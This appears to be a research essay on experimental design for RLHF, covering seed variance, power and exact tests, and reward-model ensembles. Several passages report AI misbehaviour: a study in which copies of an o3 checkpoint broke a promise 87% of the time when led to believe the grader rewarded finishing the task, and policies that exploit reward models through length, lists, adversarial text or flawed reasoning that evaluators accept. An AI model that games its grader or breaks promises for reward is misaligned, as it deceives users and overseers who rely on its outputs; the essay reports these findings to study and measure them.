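Most labs estimate σ from a handful of runs, which makes the estimate imprecise. With five runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The number of runs needed is proportional to σ², so it could be from 0.36 to 8.3 times what the lab calculates. A lab that estimates σ at 2 points and plans 7 runs to detect a 3-point effect might need as few as 3 or as many as 58.

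Colas and colleagues show that, with moderately bad luck, a lab's estimate of the variation between runs can be 40% too low when it comes from five runs. In their example, the low estimate led to 7 runs instead of the 17 needed, and 7 runs would detect the effect less than half the time. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula prescribes. Few RLHF groups could afford a 20-run pilot. A group can get part of the benefit by pooling the variation within every arm it has already trained on similar tasks, provided that none of those arms varies much more than the others.

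The second example compares two versions of DDPG, a robot-control algorithm. With five runs of each, the difference was not significant (p = 0.1), and the calculated chance of missing a real effect of the observed size was 51%. With ten runs of each, that chance fell to 19% and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). Both percentages assume a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs of each version to reach 19%.

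The same thing happened recently in computer vision. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained networks on deliberately difficult images and measured the worst error that a search could find. On one task, their method had the lowest average error over five seeds, but three of the four comparisons with other methods were not significant. One of the five runs had an error of 44 degrees, while the others were between 19 and 28.

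The first experiment had too few seeds for every comparison to reach significance. With fifteen seeds, the advantage over ordinary training was almost unchanged, at a factor of 1.62 instead of 1.63, but every comparison was significant (p ≤ 0.002).

A simulation drew scores at random from existing runs, made the competing method's errors 1.5 times as large, applied the test, and repeated this 4,000 times. The test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. Simulation suits RLHF because it doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, and occasional collapsed runs make them far from normal. However, it can only reuse failures that have already happened, so if no pilot run collapsed, it overestimates the test's power.

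Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma's setup with compressed 4-bit weights had a third of the usual spread, which cut the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to 6 or 7. But the result then applies to the compressed setup, and the method effect might be different at full precision. Using a larger test set or sampling more answers per question avoids this problem, but reduces only the evaluation part of the variance.

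### Dividing the runs between reward models and policies

In RLHF a lab has to choose how many reward models to train as well as how many policies. Suppose it trains K reward models for an arm and R policies on each. With σ²_M for the reward-model draw and σ²_P for the policy run and evaluation together, the variance of the arm's average is

(σ²_M + σ²_P/R)/K.

The cost is K(c_M + R·c_P), where c_M is the cost of a reward model and c_P the cost of a policy run. Multiplying the cost by the variance removes K and leaves two terms that depend on R:

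R·c_P·σ²_M + c_M·σ²_P/R.

Their sum is smallest when

R = √(c_M·σ²_P / (c_P·σ²_M)).

Policy training usually takes much more compute than reward-model training, because the policy must generate long responses throughout training, while the reward model makes only a pass or two through a fixed set of comparisons. Each PPO run in the RewardBench 2 experiments took 32 GPU-days. Suppose training a reward model takes 2. With the standard deviations assumed earlier for the reward-model draw, interaction, policy run and evaluation (0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points), σ²_M is 0.61 and σ²_P is 0.45, so the best R is about 0.2. Since R can't be less than 1, a lab should train a new reward model for each policy run.

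| Ten policy runs in one arm | Standard error of the arm's average | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 reward models, 1 policy on each | 0.33 | 340 |
| 5 reward models, 2 policies on each | 0.41 | 330 |
| 2 reward models, 5 policies on each | 0.59 | 324 |
| 1 reward model, 10 policies | 0.81 | 322 |

Training ten reward models instead of one adds less than 6% to the compute and cuts the variance to about a sixth. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the guessed variances. With these compute requirements, training two policies per reward model would be better only if σ²_P were more than 32 times σ²_M.

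When the upper level is expensive, it is worth doing more runs beneath each upper-level seed. If a lab varied the pretraining seed, and each new base model cost 50 times as much as everything after it, the best number of complete runs per base model would be √50, or about 7, assuming equal variances at the two levels. To measure σ²_M and σ²_P separately, a lab also needs to train at least two policies on some of its reward models.

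### What pairing saves

In a paired design, both methods run on the same reward models, and the lab analyses the difference within each pair. If the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs needed is

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ².

With the assumed variances, the shared part is 0.36 out of 1.06, so ρ is 0.34 and pairing would save about a third of the runs.

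Pairing saves less in small experiments. A paired t-test estimates the spread from n differences instead of 2n scores, so it needs about two extra pairs to correct for the small sample, compared with one extra run per arm for an unpaired test. The table gives the runs needed per arm for a 3-point effect, with these corrections included.

| Seed spread | Unpaired | Paired, ρ = 0 | Paired, ρ = 0.34 | Paired, ρ = 0.6 |
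|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 points | 45 | 46 | 31 | 20 |

Even if the scores turn out to be uncorrelated, pairing adds only one run per arm, and it halves the number of reward models to train.

Sharing also changes the best number of policies per reward model, R, because only the interaction variance σ²_g still matters and each reward model now serves two arms. The best R becomes √(c_M·σ²_P / (2c_P·σ²_g)), which is still only about 0.24 when σ²_g = 0.25.

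### Exact tests need at least six pairs

A t-test assumes roughly normal differences, and a few runs aren't enough to confirm this. An exact sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption. If the two methods are equally good and their labels are interchangeable, each pair's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore calculates the average difference for every combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

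With n pairs there are 2ⁿ combinations. The most extreme possible result is that all the differences have the same sign, and it has one mirror image, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

2/2ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

With five pairs of runs, the smallest two-sided p-value an exact paired test can give is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach p < 0.05 however large the differences are. Six pairs can reach 0.031, but only if all six favour the same method. If the true difference is 3 points, each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and scores within a pair are uncorrelated, that happens about 39% of the time. Six pairs is therefore the minimum for the paired test, and good power requires more. An unpaired exact test can reach p < 0.05 with four runs per method, because eight scores can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, which makes the smallest p-value 2/70, or 0.029.

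Ties raise the lowest possible p-value, because flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Connect Four players built on a Qwen language model, with and without extra rewards for individual moves. Over the first three seeds, the extra rewards seemed to lower the win rate by 5.6 points, but the whole deficit came from one seed. Seven more seeds gave two positive differences, two negative ones and three ties, ranging from −17 to +17 points. Even if the four non-zero differences had all been in the same direction, the p-value for these seven seeds could not have been lower than 0.125.

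Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the minimum number of seeds further. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) applies an exact rank-based test to seven pairs of seeds, then corrects across 24 comparisons. The lowest p-value seven pairs can give is 0.016, and the correction multiplies the smallest of the 24 p-values by 24, which gives 0.375. No data could therefore have made any of the comparisons significant. Significance would have required at least ten pairs. According to the paper, the number of seeds was set by budget, not by a power calculation.

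Some groups now run far more seeds than the minimum. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied why language models sometimes improve at maths when a coin toss decides their rewards. In their main control, they replaced the training questions with random tokens and either kept or removed the instruction to solve a maths problem, using 32 seeds for each condition. They tested paired differences with an exact sign-flip test and treated the seed as the unit of replication. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run with the instruction, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all runs without it.

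With thirty-two pairs, a study can detect an effect about half as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences. Mao and colleagues could run that many because each run was small. They trained only a light adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 updates, using four responses of at most 96 tokens per update. A group could compare RLHF methods with runs of this size, but would have to show that the result holds for full-length training.

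### Intervals and failed replications

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, advise against dividing results into significant and not significant. They ran five game-playing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled smaller sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Papers commonly summarised results on this benchmark by the median score across games, using three to five runs, but Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median took 50 to 100.

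"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" accepts that most groups will stay at 3 to 10 runs. It recommends that papers report an interval for the overall score and replace the median with the interquartile mean, the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately for each game. On Atari, these intervals worked well from about ten runs but were too narrow with three.

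RLHF groups should change two parts of this recipe. An Atari run trains a separate agent for each game, so luck in one game is independent of luck in another. RLHF groups evaluate the same policy on every benchmark, so the bootstrap should resample whole runs. For the search agents that Ma and colleagues trained, treating the benchmarks as independent would make the interval about a third too narrow. The interquartile mean is also awkward for a handful of language benchmarks, because it would mostly discard the hardest and easiest ones.

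A group that reports intervals can still use the power formula. A design with 80% power to detect an effect Δ gives a 95% interval that extends about 0.7Δ on either side of the estimate, so a design planned for a 3-point effect gives an interval of about ±2 points.

Intervals matter most when a replication finds no significant difference. Suppose the true gain is 3 points and the spread across seeds is 2. A lab that trains each method three times will miss the gain 71% of the time. If it then claims that the method doesn't work, its data can't support the claim. *What Outcome RL Buys* words such a result more carefully, stating that extra information about physics problems "was not shown to improve" on ordinary reinforcement learning.

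To show that an effect is absent or negligible, a lab needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin m, the smallest gain that would matter. It then carries out two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the gain is m or more, and one to reject the possibility that the loss is m or more. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires

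n ≈ 17.1 · (σ/m)² runs per arm.

Someone checking a claimed improvement usually needs only the first of the two tests, since it doesn't matter whether the method is slightly harmful. That lowers the constant to about 12.4. With a 2-point spread, ruling out a gain of 3 points takes about 6 runs per arm, ruling out 1.5 points takes 22, and ruling out 1 point takes 50. Showing that a method falls short of its published gain therefore takes far fewer runs than showing that it has no useful gain.

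The margin has to come before the results. A lab that picks it afterwards can always find one that its interval happens to satisfy.

### When one run is enough

One run per method gives 80% power when the effect is at least 2.80 · √2 ≈ 4 times the seed spread. The lab has to know the spread from earlier work, because a single run gives no information about it. For benchmark averages with a spread below 0.8 points, one run per method would be enough to detect a gap of more than about 3 points, as long as neither method is prone to collapse.

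Verma defends using a single seed to measure one finished system. The system in question used EAGLE-3, a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft several tokens for a larger one to check, and Verma measured how many drafted tokens the larger model accepted. The result varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 points between sampling temperatures, which put the uncertainty at about 2 points. This reasoning can't support a claim that a training method is stable across runs, because testing that requires more than one run.

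At the largest scale, researchers are likely to have only one training run. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They tested whether the model acted on its beliefs about what the grader, the program that scores its outputs, would reward. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and others describing one that rewards honesty. They then gave the copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

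The copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents favoured finishing the task and 9% when they favoured honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's 78-point gap is far larger than ordinary seed noise, since even the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found spanned only 9 points. The early checkpoint's 16-point gap is less certain, because the published intervals include variation among the roughly 300 test responses per condition but not variation between fine-tuning seeds.

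This is good evidence that the late checkpoint was sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, and therefore that reinforcement learning can produce such a model. It is weaker evidence that more training generally increases this sensitivity, because both checkpoints come from the same run and a second run might have developed differently.

A significance test can also be valid only for the pair of runs it compares. *CircuitLens* (2026), which chooses training problems using a model's internal reasoning circuits, compares one model trained on its selection with one trained on random problems. The first solved a net 38 more GSM8K problems than the second (p = 0.0003). The paper limits this result to that pair of runs and separately analyses the three to five seeds it ran per condition.

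### A costed plan for a claimed 3-point gain

Suppose a paper reports that a new way of optimising the policy beats PPO by 3 points on an average of several benchmarks, with one run of each method. Another lab wants to reproduce this with an 8-billion-parameter policy. It doesn't know the seed spread, so it assumes 2 points, well above the 0.3 to 0.8 that most groups have measured for such averages. It trains a fresh reward model for each pair of runs, uses it for both methods, and assumes no correlation between their scores. Under these assumptions, the lab needs nine pairs.

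Only the cost of the PPO runs is a measured figure. The others are assumptions.

| Item | Number | GPU-days each | Total GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs to check that the seed changes training | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward models, each used by both methods | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| PPO runs | 9 | 32 | 288 |
| Runs of the new method | 9 | 32 | 288 |
| Benchmark tests | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| All items | | | 613 |

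At $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $29,400. If the new method changed the reward model instead of the optimiser, the lab would need a second set of nine reward models, which would add only 3% to the cost.

Before the first run, the lab writes down which checkpoint it will test, which benchmarks it will average and how it will analyse the nine differences. After the runs, it calculates a 95% interval for the average difference. The interval has about an 80% chance of excluding zero if the true gain is 3 points, and the same chance of excluding 3 points if there is no gain.

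Selective publication has probably inflated the original estimate. If the true gain is 2 points, a reproduction with nine pairs would detect it only 46% of the time. A lab with more money could run enough pairs to detect a gain that small, or to rule out even half the claimed gain.

| Pairs | What they offer if the seed spread is 2 points | GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong order 14% of the time, even if the gain is 3 points | 69 | $3,300 |
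| 9 | 80% power for a 3-point gain | 613 | $29,400 |
| 18 | 80% power for a 2-point gain | 1,225 | $58,800 |
| 24 | 80% chance of ruling out a 1.5-point gain if there is none | 1,633 | $78,400 |

The lab can start with nine pairs and add more later, but it has to decide this in advance. Testing at nine pairs and again at 24 makes a false positive more likely, because either test could be significant by chance. The simplest correction is to require p < 0.025 in each test.

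The lab can also use the nine differences to check whether the assumed spread was right. If the real spread is 0.76 points, the interval will be about ±0.8 points, narrow enough to tell a 3-point gain from a 1-point gain. If the spread is 5 points, the interval will be about ±5.4 points. The lab should then report that the reproduction was inconclusive and that a proper test would take about 46 pairs.

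## What checks with several reward models can and cannot show

A lab that trains nine reward models for a reproduction can also use them to check the finished policies. Each policy learns from one of them, its driving reward model. The other eight had no influence on that policy, so they can serve as held-out reward models, which only score its responses. Three such checks test whether an improvement depends on one reward model's seed. They add little computation, because scoring a response takes far less than training on it.

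### Scoring every policy with every reward model

For the first check, the lab needs the policies from both arms, all the reward models, and prompts that no policy trained on. It samples responses from each policy and from the starting model, and scores every response with every reward model. To put the reward models on a common scale, it subtracts the starting model's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The output is a table with a row for each policy and a column for each reward model.

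Suppose a lab runs methods A and B with each of three reward models. A1 is the policy that method A trained with reward model 1, and so on.

| Policy | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Score from model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| A3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| B1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| B2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| B3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The diagonal of each method's block shows each policy's score from the reward model it was trained on. These scores average 2.4 for A and 2.0 for B. The scores from the other reward models average 1.05 for A and 1.40 for B. Method A is better at raising the score it trains on, but only 44% of its gain appears under the other reward models, compared with 70% of B's.

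Before attributing the pattern to the method, the lab should check how far each policy moved from the starting model. A weaker KL penalty or a longer run could produce the same pattern, so the lab should compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Scores also normally drop from the diagonal to the rest of the table, so it should compare the size of that drop between the two methods. Even the best-of-n outputs chosen by the largest TL;DR reward models kept only 76% of their gain when scored by reward models with different pretraining.

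If A had won both on and off the diagonal, its advantage would not depend on the driving reward model's seed, but it could still come from an error that all three reward models share. The six off-diagonal scores per method come from only three policies and three reward models, so they are not six independent results. They give one paired difference for each driving model (−0.30, −0.40 and −0.35).

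Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early version of this check by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy with one model and scored the results with the other. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two reward models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

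### Tracking rank agreement during training

The lab runs the second check during policy training. At regular intervals, it samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy and ranks them with every reward model. To measure agreement, it averages the Spearman correlation between the rankings over all pairs of reward models, then plots this average against training steps.

If agreement between the reward models falls during training, this suggests that the policy has started to write responses whose ranking depends on the reward model's seed. Further gains in the score used for training are then less likely to carry over to other reward models. But agreement can also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike. To check for this, the lab can have the reward models rank a second set that mixes responses from several checkpoints, which should vary more in quality.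 If agreement falls there too, similarity is a less likely explanation.

A flat curve is less reassuring, because the check compares a policy's responses only with one another. If all five summaries of a post are far too long, the reward models can still agree perfectly on their order. The first check includes the starting model's responses, so it can catch this problem, but only if some of the reward models penalise the extra length.

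Researchers can also track the variance of the reward models' scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on the average score of five reward models that differed only by seed. The variance among the five scores nearly tripled during training. With a quarter of the preference labels flipped, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the reward limited that growth to about 20%.

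The last figure isn't evidence that the reward models had become more reliable, because the policy had learned to avoid responses on which those five models disagreed. A lab that includes disagreement between reward models in the reward needs to run the check with other reward models.

### Comparing disagreement on new and familiar text

For the third check, the lab takes held-out preference pairs and a second set of pairs, each with one response from the trained policy and one from the starting model. It counts how often two reward models prefer different responses in each set. A much higher rate on the second set means the reward models extrapolate differently to the policy's text. Similar rates mean the check has found no such problem. Reward models disagree more often when the two responses in a pair have similar scores, so the average score gap should be similar in both sets.

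The lab should measure disagreement about the gap between two responses' scores, not about single scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten output layers on one Gemma model, and their results show how much this matters. These are the average variances across the ten layers, on a scoring scale from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench category | Score of the preferred response | Gap between preferred and rejected |
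|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Single scores suggest that the layers disagree least on Chat. The gaps show that they disagree most there, and hardly at all on Reasoning.

Disagreement between reward models is better at detecting unfamiliar text than at measuring quality. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter "gold" model. On ordinary responses, disagreement between the two correlated at only −0.05 with the gold score. They then trained a policy to write responses that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored very low. On those responses, the correlation was −0.70.

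The second correlation may partly reflect low scores from the second model, because the paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for a difference that weights the second model more heavily. The attack was very effective, and it also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading public reward models, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

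This suggests using disagreement among the reward models as a warning. A lab can set a disagreement threshold that 2.5% of the starting model's responses exceed, then measure the share of the trained policy's responses that exceed it. If the share rises to 20%, someone should read those responses. Below the threshold, differences in disagreement are almost no help in judging which response is better.

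### How many reward models, and from which base models

The normal model of reward errors used earlier gives a rough idea of how many reward models are worth combining. If a lab averages the scores of K reward models, the shared error variance S stays the same and the seed-specific variance U falls to U/K. The average true improvement from best-of-n becomes

c_n · T / √(T + S + U/K).

With n = 16, T = 1 and S = U = 0.5, the improvement is:

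| Reward models averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True improvement | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 |

Five reward models provide about three quarters of the benefit of an unlimited number. Also removing the error that the models share would raise the improvement to 1.77, but adding seeds cannot remove that error. Coste and colleagues found a similar levelling off in practice. Ensembles of four reward models differed noticeably from ensembles of three, but usually little from ensembles of five.

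Adding reward models with different pretraining helps more than adding fine-tunings of one base model. For the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models, the estimated correlation between two models' scores was 0.90 when they shared pretraining and 0.77 when they didn't. Averaging many fine-tunings of one base model could therefore remove about 10% of the variance in scores, while averaging over pretrainings as well could remove about 23%.

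Most labs can't pretrain five base models, but they can fine-tune public ones from different developers. At the 2 GPU-days per reward model assumed earlier, training five would take less than a third of the compute of one PPO run. These models differ in architecture and training data as well as seed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining seed. These differences are useful for checking a policy, provided that the models are similarly accurate. A weak reward model will disagree with the others because it makes more mistakes.

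### Training on the combined score of an ensemble

The same reward models can also supply the training reward, as an ensemble. A pretrain ensemble combines models with different pretraining seeds, and a fine-tune ensemble combines models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The table shows four ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one number, using invented scores from five reward models.

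| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Q: poor, one model overrates it | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9, 4.0 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| R: poor, all models overrate it | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.94 |

Between P and Q, only the mean picks the wrong response. The other three rules limit the harm from one faulty reward model, but they require the reward models to share a zero point. When R is available, all four rules pick R.

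In real data, the choice of rule mattered less than the example suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of 64 TL;DR summaries. They then used the larger T5-XXL reward model to measure how often the picks beat a summary from the starting policy. Picks made with a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average.

| Rule | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
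|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

When the reward models' scores were averaged, using five fine-tunings of one base model added 2.0 points, and using five separate pretrainings instead added another 2.7. On HELPFULNESS, with 32 responses, the win rates were 77.9% for single models, 80.5% for the fine-tune ensemble and 81.6% for the pretrain ensemble. The extra gain from varying the pretraining was measured with only five base models per size.

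Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning, but they didn't always prevent overoptimisation. The table shows T5-XXL's average scores for TL;DR policies trained with PPO. The ensembles used the median rule.

| Reward model size and KL penalty | Single | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, β = 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| 220 million, β = 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.94 | −0.87 |
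| 770 million, β = 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| 770 million, β = 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 2.01 |
| 3 billion, β = 0.03 | 1.59 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| 3 billion, β = 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.21 | 2.43 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score for single models and fine-tune ensembles at both 220 million and 770 million parameters. It also lowered the score for pretrain ensembles at 220 million parameters, but raised it at 770 million.

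### Why another experiment found larger benefits

Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with fine-tune ensembles alone. They used five reward models, with 44 million parameters each, to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with the average single model, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Scoring each response by the lowest of its five rewards, or by their mean minus a multiple of their variance, prevented overoptimisation completely. Using the plain mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

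With PPO, those two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to avoid overoptimisation, and the larger penalty noticeably lowered the final score.

The conclusions probably differ mainly because the labels came from different sources. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the policies. Its scores are correct by definition, so if it favours long answers, longer answers count as an improvement and not as a shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their TL;DR and HELPFULNESS reward models on human preferences, so habits of the raters and gaps in the data could mislead every reward model in the same direction. The random label flips, by contrast, don't favour any particular style.

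Distribution shift was probably also smaller in the synthetic experiment, because its preference pairs came from the fine-tuned starting model. The HELPFULNESS responses came from a much larger language model. Training length may have mattered too. Coste and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments for 3,000 steps, and Eisenstein and colleagues ran theirs for 20,000, though a step may not represent the same amount of training in both.

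In both experiments, ensembles usually beat single reward models. The results differ on whether cautious rules beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best or close to it, but the cautious rules were slightly ahead with their smaller TL;DR reward models. That exception fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who used even smaller models.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

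An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much memory and computation to score a response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single network:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M)/M.

The weights of the M reward models can be averaged because the models all come from the same pretrained model and stay close enough for their weights to be compatible. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally ruin them. The averaged model was at least as accurate as the separate models were on average. To keep the models from being too similar, Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, the learning rate, the dropout rate and the fine-tuning checkpoint from which each model started.

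They also argue that weight averaging suppresses quirks of individual runs. In a simplified two-layer model, if a share p of runs learn a feature, averaging the runs' scores multiplies that feature's contribution by p, while averaging their weights multiplies it by p². For a feature that only 20% of runs learn, these factors are 0.2 and 0.04. In an experiment with 25% of labels swapped, the weight average memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the score average. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution either way, and they acknowledge that a shared reliance on summary length would probably survive averaging.

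On TL;DR, a policy trained with six averaged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the reward models' training data. The 79.4% comes from comparing one policy at 3,500 steps with another at 3,000, so it doesn't show how much the advantage varies between seeds. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimisation but did not raise the peak.

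Weight averaging beat score averaging when both used two models. To save computation, the team didn't test larger score ensembles, so the advantage of six weight-averaged models over two averaged scores partly reflects the number of models. Weight averaging also can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which gave the best results in the T5 experiments. It leaves only one reward model, so a lab that wants to measure disagreement has to keep the originals.

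### Whether ensembles narrow the seed spread

Averaging reward models should make final policies more alike, because it cancels some of the variation from the reward-model draw. With the variances assumed earlier, the reward-model draw and interaction contribute 0.61 to the total variance, and the policy run and evaluation contribute 0.45. If each policy had its own ensemble of five independent reward models, and this cut the 0.61 to a fifth, the seed spread would fall from 1.03 to 0.76 points. A fine-tune ensemble would reduce it less, because its members share the same pretraining and averaging them doesn't cancel the variation from pretraining.

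No published study appears to have tested this directly. A test needs many separate ensembles, each with its own policy. Coste and colleagues ran three PPO seeds on the same ensemble, which measures only the variation between policy runs. Detecting a reduction in spread from 1.03 to 0.76 points with 80% power would take more than 80 policies per arm, because a spread is much harder to estimate than an average.

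*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the spread between runs for one ensemble, though it combines programmed reward functions instead of learned reward models. Three GRPO runs with the same combination had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in accuracy on GSM8K. The paper gives no matching figure for a single reward function, so the result doesn't show whether combining them reduced the spread. Training also collapsed when one bad reward function was combined with three sound ones.

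The closest evidence with learned reward models comes from Banerjee and colleagues. In their experiment with 20 output layers, they trained each policy on one layer's scores and estimated the variance from the other 19. They compared plain PPO with two adjusted versions. One subtracts 0.1 times the variance from each score. The other, which they call RAPO, subtracts a baseline and then divides by the variance, so uncertain scores have less influence. The table shows how often the trained policy was no better than the starting one.

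| Training reward | Pythia, KL limit 1 | Pythia, KL limit 8 | Qwen, KL limit 1 | Qwen, KL limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 16.2% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 64.3% |
| Score − 0.1 × variance | 16.3% | 37.2% | 33.8% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 16.3% | 24.7% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

RAPO greatly reduced failures for Qwen and helped Pythia at the looser limit. Final scores may have varied less between reward models or been higher on average, and a failure rate can't distinguish the two. Subtracting the variance barely helped, although Coste and colleagues had found a similar penalty effective. Their version also averaged five reward models, which may explain some of its benefit.

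Estimating variances from very few reward models can be worse than ignoring them. In a simulated problem with known rewards, the failure rate was 0.8% with the exact variances, 2.3% with estimates from five models, 3.4% with the variances ignored, and 5.2% with estimates from three models.

### Errors that every reward model shares

None of these checks or ensembles can remove an error that all the reward models make. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the style of trained policies with the preference data. On HELPFULNESS, three of the five policies trained on single reward models wrote about half of their replies as lists, against about 8% in the preference data. A policy trained on the average of all five scores did the same, even though the reward models had different pretraining.

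On TL;DR, the ensemble doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post, even though preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On XSum/NLI, policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles measure uncertainty. The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they can all extend the same pattern with confidence. If slightly longer summaries tended to win in the data, every reward model may give much longer ones very high scores. Cross-scoring would then show an improvement, and the reward models could agree throughout training.

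*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on n of them approaches the best achievable true reward, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the errors share a bias, training converges instead to the best policy for the biased reward. Adding reward models could therefore reduce the variation between seeds while leaving every policy with the same fault.

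Simple counts can catch some of these faults without a reward model. A lab can compare its policies' responses with the preference data on length, list use and copying. But someone has to think of the right statistic first, and the best way to find it is to read a sample of responses.

### An evaluator from another model family

T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the smaller T5 reward models, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. For each prompt, they used it to compare the trained policy's response with the starting policy's. They presented the two responses in both orders, sampled eight judgments for each order and took the majority.

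Ensembles also beat single reward models in the PaLM-2 evaluation, which makes it less likely that their advantage was an artefact of the shared data. However, the PaLM-2 evaluation showed more overoptimisation than the T5-XXL one, with win rates falling for some policies that had moved far from the starting model. A lab that had used only T5-XXL would have overestimated how far it could safely train.

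Reward models from different families are less likely to share errors, but they still can. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on maths problems, using as the reward the average verdict of four language models: the Qwen model itself and one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, because the policy had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise notes that evaluators built from different seeds or models may still make the same errors once a policy starts to exploit them.

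Adding more evaluators helps little if their errors are correlated, for the same reason that adding policy runs on one reward model helps little. If the evaluators are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging more never reduces it further than two independent ones would.

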